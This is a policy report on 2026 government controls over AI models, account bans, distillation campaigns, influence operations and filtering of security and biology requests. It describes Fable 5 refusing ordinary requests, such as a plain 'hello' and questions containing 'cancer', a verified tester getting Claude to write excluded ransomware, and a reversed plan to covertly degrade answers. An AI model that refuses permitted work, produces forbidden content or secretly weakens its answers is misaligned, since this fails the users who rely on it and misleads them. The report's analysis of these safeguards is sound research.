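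Mythos 5 came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex and for their foreign employees. The list held roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. A Canadian engineer at a listed American company could therefore use the model when an American engineer at an unlisted one could not. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the government lifted the rest of the order on 30 June. Lutnick had reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

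In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft scale rates a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could learn the method.

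Supporters of the order can fairly say that all this happened within three weeks of a demand the company had resisted. HSF Kramer also thinks that cooperating may have been more effective for Anthropic than suing. The severity scale is probably the most useful result, because on 12 June the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was. The finding would have scored low for capability gain on Anthropic's own draft criteria, since weaker models could do the same.

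The new filter is weaker evidence that the pressure worked. It blocks work that Anthropic describes as defensive and widely available elsewhere, and the company admits it also stops a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the state of the old safeguards hardly amounted to an emergency.

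The order may also have changed the incentives of outside testers. A tester who reports a minor bypass and then sees the government withdraw the product may hesitate to report the next one, particularly if the tester's employer sells that product. A tester who works for a rival might be more willing to report.

### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

BIS can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular kind of transaction and takes effect at once, without a public rule or public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters normally concern specific customers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, as was restricting the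 "mere usage" of a model, in the words of Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

The letter was lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have meant.

| What counts as the export | Whom a licence would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Foreign staff who work with the files | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
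| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Lutnick named the models and no type of answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules |

The government's legal argument is strongest for the weights, because giving them to a foreign employee is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein warns that this kind of control could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the filters.

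The theory about answers has some support in the regulations, which define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a restricted hacking tool might qualify, even if a model wrote them. But that would justify controlling those instructions, not Fable 5 as a whole, which also drafts contracts and corrects spreadsheets. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate such instructions from ordinary work, which brings the dispute back to the Amazon report.

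Treating all use as an export is the most ambitious theory and the weakest. A user in Toronto sends a question and receives text, without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" unless it reveals the technology itself. The government's best reply is that answers alone still allow distillation. The article compares this to software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, with great effort, yet BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

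Congress has also acted as though existing law does not cover remote use. According to Rozenshtein, the House passed its January bill on cloud access because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online. The November rule on rented computing power avoided the question by attaching the licence to the chips.

### One customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce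 had exceeded its powers under export law and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that the models' answers are informational material, which a separate sanctions law protects from presidential bans.

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Judges rarely decide disputes over orders that have been lifted, but they can if the government is likely to repeat the conduct, which Lutnick's reservation might help Legion show. Until a court takes up the question, the government can send a similar letter to another company. Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit, had daily talks with officials and got the order lifted, while a customer of Legion's size was not part of those talks and could only sue.

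### Twenty approved customers for GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, without a licence requirement. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, for 20 partners at first, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.

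OpenAI did not disclose who the partners were or what kinds of organisation they came from, so outsiders cannot tell how many were small firms. The procedure probably favoured large customers. A small firm could not apply to the government and had no published criteria to meet. It needed OpenAI to nominate it, and OpenAI had only about 20 places at first. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, companies and cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default.

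The administration approved a general release on 8 July, so the partners had a 12-day head start. That is a modest advantage if it happens once. But if a company released a major model every four months and gave trusted partners each one 30 days early, firms off the list would be a version behind for a quarter of the time.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The basis for such a system is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. Officials finished the detailed framework in August and decided to share it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, an Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that even those companies were working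 largely from memory. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said the White House had still not published the framework.

The known details come from people who attended the meetings and spoke to reporters. An August Axios *Scoop* (2026) describes a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined. During the review, the developer must store the model securely, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The framework excludes open models and will probably also leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

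Small developers therefore avoid the cost of review for now. But a growing company cannot calculate whether officials will consider its model state of the art, as it can estimate whether a training run will pass 10^26 operations. Small customers are not subject to review, but a delay still affects them. They also cannot judge their chances of qualifying as a "trusted partner", because the term has no public definition.

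The framework excludes open models, which protects hobbyists and the firms that build on free weights. It also limits the framework's effect on adversaries, who can download those models. If a 30-day review delayed every closed release and open developers kept their pace, the 93-day gap between the best public closed and open models would shrink to about 63 days. Cyber defenders who aren't on the trusted list would lose about a third of their lead over anyone using the best open model.

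Critics from different political camps call the result licensing in practice. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) describes "a licensing system in disguise". From the left, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse a voluntary request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to halt a dangerous model. It objects to the secrecy, because under unpublished rules officials could give one political party early access and deny it to the other without anyone knowing.

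A White House spokesman told Axios for *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* that the administration is balancing innovation against security risks to the United States and its allies. In response to the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single option. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that open Chinese models would make an attractive back-up for some purposes, though he doubted that any country could yet replace American suppliers. A foreign company that downloads such a model breaks no rule, and the American government cannot shut the model off by sending a letter.

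## Account bans by AI companies

Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, without needing an instruction from the US government. A ban cuts one customer off from every Claude model, permanently unless an appeal succeeds. Bans far outnumber every government sanction described so far; in the American chip-smuggling cases, for example, prosecutors charged 13 people.

### From a signal to a ban

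Companies collect some signals from what a user writes or uploads. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers part of the Claude.ai service from May to December 2025, the company runs several "classifiers" alongside each conversation, each a version of Claude prompted or trained to recognise one kind of violation. It also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Other signals come from the account, such as the country it connects from, the payment card, and the timing and volume of requests. OpenAI also has investigators who search for particular harms, such as fraud, and accepts reports from outsiders.

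Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to break its usage policy. It may ban users for repeated violations, for breaking the terms of service or for opening an account in a country it does not serve. For companies that connect their own software to Claude, warnings depend on how much violating activity Anthropic sees across the whole account. For example, if a start-up runs a homework helper for 20,000 pupils through one account and 200 of them send abusive requests, the start-up gets the warning and would lose the account in a ban.

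Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing. Banned users can appeal by logging in with the closed account and filling in a form. On its help page, Anthropic apologises for slow replies, which it attributes to a recent launch and more email. Banned subscribers can export their data, but the company may limit the export depending on the violation.

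The most serious cases go to the authorities. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child-abuse reports. About 84 per cent came from matches with known images, where mistakes are unlikely. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for uncatalogued images, where a mistake could bring an innocent parent to police attention.

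### Bans and appeals

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The two rows between them in the table come from Anthropic's August 2025 and January 2026 updates.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
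| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The last column includes only mistakes that someone contested and a reviewer then recognised, so it doesn't show that Anthropic gets 99.6 per cent of its bans right. If one in five wrongly banned users appeals and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those mistakes, the 42,000 reversals would imply about 262,000 wrongful bans, or 2.3 per cent of the total. If only one in 20 of them appeals and reviewers recognise half of the mistakes, the figure would be 1.68 million, or about 15 per cent.

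The 10.6 per cent is not an error rate either, because appeals probably include a much larger share of innocent people than bans do. A fraudster with 500 scripted accounts opens new ones, while a teacher who has no idea what she did wrong appeals. Some guilty people also appeal, since they have nothing to lose, and reviewers may let a few of them back in.

In 2026, however, the number of bans grew eightfold and the number of reversals 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5 per cent. Automated systems may have made more mistakes as they closed more accounts, or reviewers may have become more generous. Anthropic may also have counted more kinds of bans. In August 2025 it described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, but from January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Rechecking a random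 sample of bans would distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic's totals include no such check.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for data and child-abuse reports (126,597 in the first half of 2026) but gives no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI does file data on its enforcement in the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings under the heading for suspensions and may record several actions against a single item. Its count of suspensions would therefore be larger than the number of people who lost access.

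Appeals succeed far more often on online platforms in general, according to EU figures. Platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Those decisions include removed posts, reduced visibility and closed accounts, and a platform can reread a post more easily than it can judge months of conversations. The gap might mean that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes or that it admits fewer of them.

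Europeans can also take a platform's decision to an outside dispute body, such as the Appeals Centre. In the vast majority of the Centre's cases about closed accounts, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to give it the content it needed for an independent review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

A ban can be wrong even if the appeal fails. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an American living in the Baltics describes a mass ban that the company soon recognised as a mistake. The user appealed at once and received an automatic refusal. OpenAI later restored the accounts of people who had not appealed, but support staff told the user that they could not override a refused appeal. This is one customer's unconfirmed version, but if it is accurate, users who appealed promptly fared worse than those who did not appeal.

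### Banned for living in the wrong country

AI companies also decide which countries to serve. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Anthropic counts location bans together with its other bans, so its total of 11.4 million bans may include a student in Wuhan who wanted essay help as well as people who wrote malware.

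A student banned for using an AI service from an unsupported country has broken the company's rules, so this report counts the ban as a punishment even though he harmed nobody. A classmate who reads the list of supported countries and gives up has been deterred. A German tourist who loses her account because the company's software misread her login from a Shanghai hotel would be a false positive, and this report would count her loss as a burden.

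Anyone can get past a simple location check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, so the check mainly stops people who don't bother to hide their location or don't know how. The Russian and Iranian propagandists whom OpenAI banned in 2026 had all connected through VPNs. A company can look for the addresses that VPN services use, but many lawful customers also use VPNs, for privacy or because their employer requires it.

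### 24,000 accounts and three laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
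| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, and grades for other answers | Technical data sent with the requests, which Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer | The same kind of data, which matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | The same kind of data, shared infrastructure and timing that fitted its published product plans |

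The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so no single account had to look strange. Individual prompts also seemed harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full. It noticed variations of such prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods or sent synchronized requests.

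The laboratories could use Claude through resellers, which run large networks of accounts that Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". The accounts are spread over Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller sends its traffic through others and opens a replacement. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, who presumably included ordinary people in China with no other way to reach Claude.

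Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It published no logs that outsiders could check. It also has a commercial interest in the accusation and used it to argue for chip export controls. Much of the reaction was unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in 2025 over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That may make the complaint hypocritical, but it doesn't affect whether the accusation is true.

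### What the laboratories did next

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Public exposure does not seem to have stopped Moonshot either. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, four months after the earlier accusation against Moonshot. The model was offline for part of June and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot would have had at most about five weeks to collect the data.

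The agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the original three. They described resellers known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions that teams of developers bought in bulk and shared, and software that switched to another route as soon as one was blocked. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

Parts of the advisory may be unreliable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an account. The agencies may also have relied partly on the AI companies' own data, in which case their agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it seems.

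Anthropic's figures rose too. Its September threat report named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is more than nine times the February total for three companies, though better detection could explain some of the increase. The operators used stolen credit cards and access keys, so some of the accounts belonged to innocent customers, who risked a large bill or a ban. Some laboratories also secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

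Neither set of accusations measures how much of China's progress in AI depends on copying, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. The accused companies had lost little besides accounts. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits when it made its accusation in February, and by mid-October none of the companies had been placed on the Entity List for distillation.

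The countermeasures also affected other customers. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Students, researchers and small firms use the same routes. In October the company reported more success with different measures, including the limits on editing conversation histories. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that these measures cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 per cent.

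A cut of that size would matter far more than any number of bans. But if Alibaba's traffic fell by 90 per cent, about 15 million exchanges would remain, almost as many as the February account attributed to the three companies. Anthropic can also measure only the distillation it recognises, so if a laboratory learned to pass as an ordinary customer, its distillation would wrongly appear to have stopped.

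The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which could spoil a laboratory's training data without revealing that anyone had noticed. In one respect this would be worse than a ban for a programmer wrongly suspected, who could appeal the loss of an account but would have no reason to complain about slightly worse answers. The warning signs that the agencies suggest include new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately, which an enthusiastic new subscriber might also do.

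### Propagandists on ChatGPT

OpenAI looks for covert influence operations and publishes what it finds. It exposed 30 in the two and a half years to October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October, covers one Russian and one Iranian case.

The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, which is how OpenAI learned what they were doing. They claimed that in May 2026 they posed as a Peruvian education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using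 ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets from July 2025 to October 2026. The operation ran for about 15 months before OpenAI exposed it, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

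OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. The Russian operation scored 5, the highest rating OpenAI had given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian group's articles scored 4 and its social media comments 2. OpenAI banned the accounts only after the Russian operation had drawn in a politician and the Iranian one had been publishing articles for months. The bans could not remove what was already published. Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages, while Daily Kos left its posts up.

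A ban may not stop such an operation. In most cases OpenAI did not see the Russians using its models to create campaign material, and unwitting employees in Latin America did much of the research, so without ChatGPT the Russians would mostly have had to write their own progress reports. OpenAI (2025) had already found a Russian operation active again a year after first reporting on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another repeat offender that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, as part of a wider effort that ran Chinese models on its own machines.

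All these cases involve people OpenAI found. An analyst at Clemson University told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that it helped get them caught. Operators who write their own memos or use a downloaded model would not appear in a threat report.

A small amount of AI use can expose a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how a few AI-written social media posts led investigators to the "International Burke Institute", a supposed research body whose website dated from February 2025. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of other people's work. OpenAI exposed the campaign before it had reached many people or had much effect. The published report probably did more damage than the bans, because editors and other platforms could now recognise the institute's name.

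### What a ban costs

If a fraudulent account costs $20 to set up, replacing all 24,000 accounts in the February case once would cost $480,000, or 3 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. Even if bans forced each account to be replaced ten times, the total would be $4.8 million, compared with about $139 million to rent the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations.

A freelance programmer who bills $500 a day and needs two days to move to a rival's tool loses $1,000, or 50 times what the reseller pays for an account. Having rivals to move to limits the loss. A small firm that has built a product on Claude loses more, since it has to rewrite and test the software while customers wait. A large company usually has a contract, a named contact and a second supplier.

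Bans still deter people with thin margins. Many of the 11.4 million accounts probably belonged to spammers and petty fraudsters, who make little money from each account. If an account brings in $5 before the company closes it and costs $20 to replace, the business loses money and stops. A laboratory that values each exchange far above 3 cents keeps paying.

Monitoring the accounts the laboratories use may be more useful than closing them. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and learned how the campaign worked from start to finish. A banned operator learns that something gave the account away. But the operator collects more answers each day the account stays open, so the AI company has to decide when it has learned enough.

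Bans are harder to evade when AI companies share what they learn. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and the American agencies want providers to compare their data routinely. If one company blocked a reseller, others would then watch for the same cards and addresses. They would also watch for a university's shared internet address if it had ended up among the shared indicators, and the university's students would have to appeal to each company separately.

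Companies could reduce the harm to ordinary customers by treating old and new accounts differently. The accounts that banned users open as replacements are new, whereas an ordinary customer's account often has months of payments and varied use. A company could warn such a customer and allow a week to respond before closing the account. Thieves who steal established accounts would also get that week, so the company would still need to freeze any account whose use suddenly changed.

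## Automated blocking of security and biology work

AI companies can also block a single request without closing the account. This does less harm than a ban but affects far more people. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's filters were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Most of the people affected had probably broken no rule.

### From a request to a weaker model

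The filters are classifiers, like the ones that help Anthropic decide which accounts to ban. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its staff write rules about what to allow, turn the rules into training examples, and train the classifier on those examples. A classifier typically scores how likely each request is to be dangerous, and the system acts if the score passes a cut-off. Anthropic's classifiers also check the model's answers.

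When a Fable 5 classifier flags a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, which in June was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and for most purposes it is much better than a refusal.

The choice of cut-off determines who is harmed by a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless requests about computer security. A high cut-off might block 900 of the dangerous requests and 10 of the harmless ones, while a low one might block 990 and 200. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Because attackers are so rare among users, even a far more accurate filter would mostly block lawful people.

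### Why attack and defence look alike

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. A tester can ask an AI model exactly the same questions as an attacker, because only the tester has the company's permission, and that permission doesn't appear in the text. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, describes this as the central dilemma of AI security.

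Legitimate biology research can also look like dangerous work. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's August post adds that sophisticated attackers know this and can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

In July Anthropic published a list that sorts security requests into four groups. "Dual use" here means useful to both attackers and defenders.

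| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can tell who is trustworthy |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
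| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, as Anthropic admits. It blocks them anyway because it thinks attackers gain far more from them.

The boundaries also change. The study of malware was listed as benign in July, but by October Anthropic was warning that its filters might interrupt malware analysis unless the user had joined its verification programme.

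### The complaints of June 2026

Amazon's researchers, whose report led to the government's June order, had asked Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and it refused. *16th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) attributes this detail to Kate Moussouris, who had called the testers' requests ordinary defensive work. But Anthropic's own list puts much code review of this kind in a group where the filters still block a large fraction of requests.

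Other users reported odder refusals. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes two bug reports, one about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!" and one from a user who wanted help editing a CV for an application security job. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a Reddit post whose author said that every question about software security research went to Opus 4.8.

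Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic planned to subtly degrade Fable's answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models. This was a worse kind of safeguard because users would not have known about it. After an outcry, Anthropic made it visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

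Anthropic defends the strict launch by saying the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. This argument is stronger than it may sound to a frustrated biologist, because she would have been using an older model during the delay anyway. The strict filter left her roughly no worse off, and everyone else got the new model sooner. But the argument depends on the filters loosening afterwards. The biology filters did loosen, with a substantial update on 7 August, but the security filters first became stricter because the classifier Anthropic trained to end the government's order flagged more harmless coding requests than the previous one.

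### What the published rates measure

The figure of under 5 per cent comes from early data on real use, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. It counts sessions with a fallback, whether or not the filter was right. It is also an average over all users, including those who do no security or biology work. If 4 per cent of all sessions had a fallback, 5 per cent of sessions concerned security or biology, and all the fallbacks came from those, the filters would have interrupted 80 per cent of security and biology sessions.

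*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that fallback rates in outside tests varied by benchmark and reached 100 per cent on ProgramBench. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because they could not readily tell whether they were testing it or Opus 4.8.

In Anthropic's own testing, the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Anthropic also found that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, so most of the reduction should benefit patients, students and doctors.

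The evidence on missed attacks is more reassuring for the company. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about cyberattacks and found that it complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known techniques for getting past filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test.

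A false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. To estimate it, a company could have specialists label a random sample of security and biology requests and compare their labels with what the filter did. If the company published the rate separately for each profession, a penetration tester would learn far more than from an average over all sessions.

### Verified access at Anthropic

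Verified access means fewer restrictions for users who prove their identity and profession. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with one level of access, which it split into three in October. The table follows the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
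| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plan needed | Any paid plan | Enterprise or programming interface | Enterprise or programming interface |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and declares that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

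Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm with none of these needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Every applicant at this level must also declare that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access.

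Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting under published bug bounty schemes. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must apply again for each service. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, so a start-up building such a tool has to wait.

No level permits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, or physical damage, but the filters may not enforce these limits. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Claude Code blocked a question in April about settings in a common programming tool. Helton, a professional security tester, applied to the programme and was approved after a few days. The approval excluded ransomware, but Claude wrote some for Helton, who judged the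 verification process not very robust. The October tiers require considerably more from applicants, but still rely on applicants' own declarations that they have the extra security controls.

### Verified access at OpenAI

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's help page, an individual needs a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes government ID. Organisations apply separately and answer questions about who they are and what work they do.

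A Blue user gets fewer refusals on some models but needs Red approval to get fewer on Astra, OpenAI's flagship line. OpenAI refuses applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. If the check fails, support staff can neither override nor explain the result.

The process also goes wrong for people who have passed it. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification and removed access from the Blue users affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, but did not guarantee approval. They had done nothing wrong, and some will have lost a working tool in the middle of a job.

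### Who gets through easily

A bank's security team should have little trouble with either company, because it has a registered employer, a company email address, and an administrator who can fill in the form. An established testing firm with published work can reach the higher levels too.

An independent bug hunter can get Defense Access, but it does not cover developing exploits. A two-person testing firm founded six months ago fails Anthropic's one-year rule unless it has an accreditation, the forum membership or a CVE credit. A 17-year-old who finds flaws in school software cannot join OpenAI's programme. Hobbyists and students over 18 may apply, but they must first pay for a plan and then describe their security work to OpenAI, which is looking for people who do such work regularly.

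Honest researchers who live under governments that Anthropic distrusts have the hardest time, because better evidence doesn't help them. Anthropic says it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible worries, but the researchers cannot do anything about them.

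A state-backed group might find the paperwork easier than an honest newcomer does. It can register a company, wait a year, hire two certified testers and produce a plausible report for a friendly client, whereas a small new firm can't wait that long. Independent evidence such as an accreditation is harder to fake, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it is also the most expensive kind for genuine applicants to get.

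### Biologists

Biologists waited longer for verified access. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and promised an access programme for a small number of researchers. After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

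Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's most capable model for this work as available to vetted organisations. Approval under the cyber programme does not loosen the biology filters.

Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, a separate scheme, suggests who can easily prove that they work in this field. Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory at a university or nonprofit institute, who can then add the rest of the group, including doctoral students. An amateur biologist or a researcher between jobs has no laboratory head to add them.

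### Protection for independent testers

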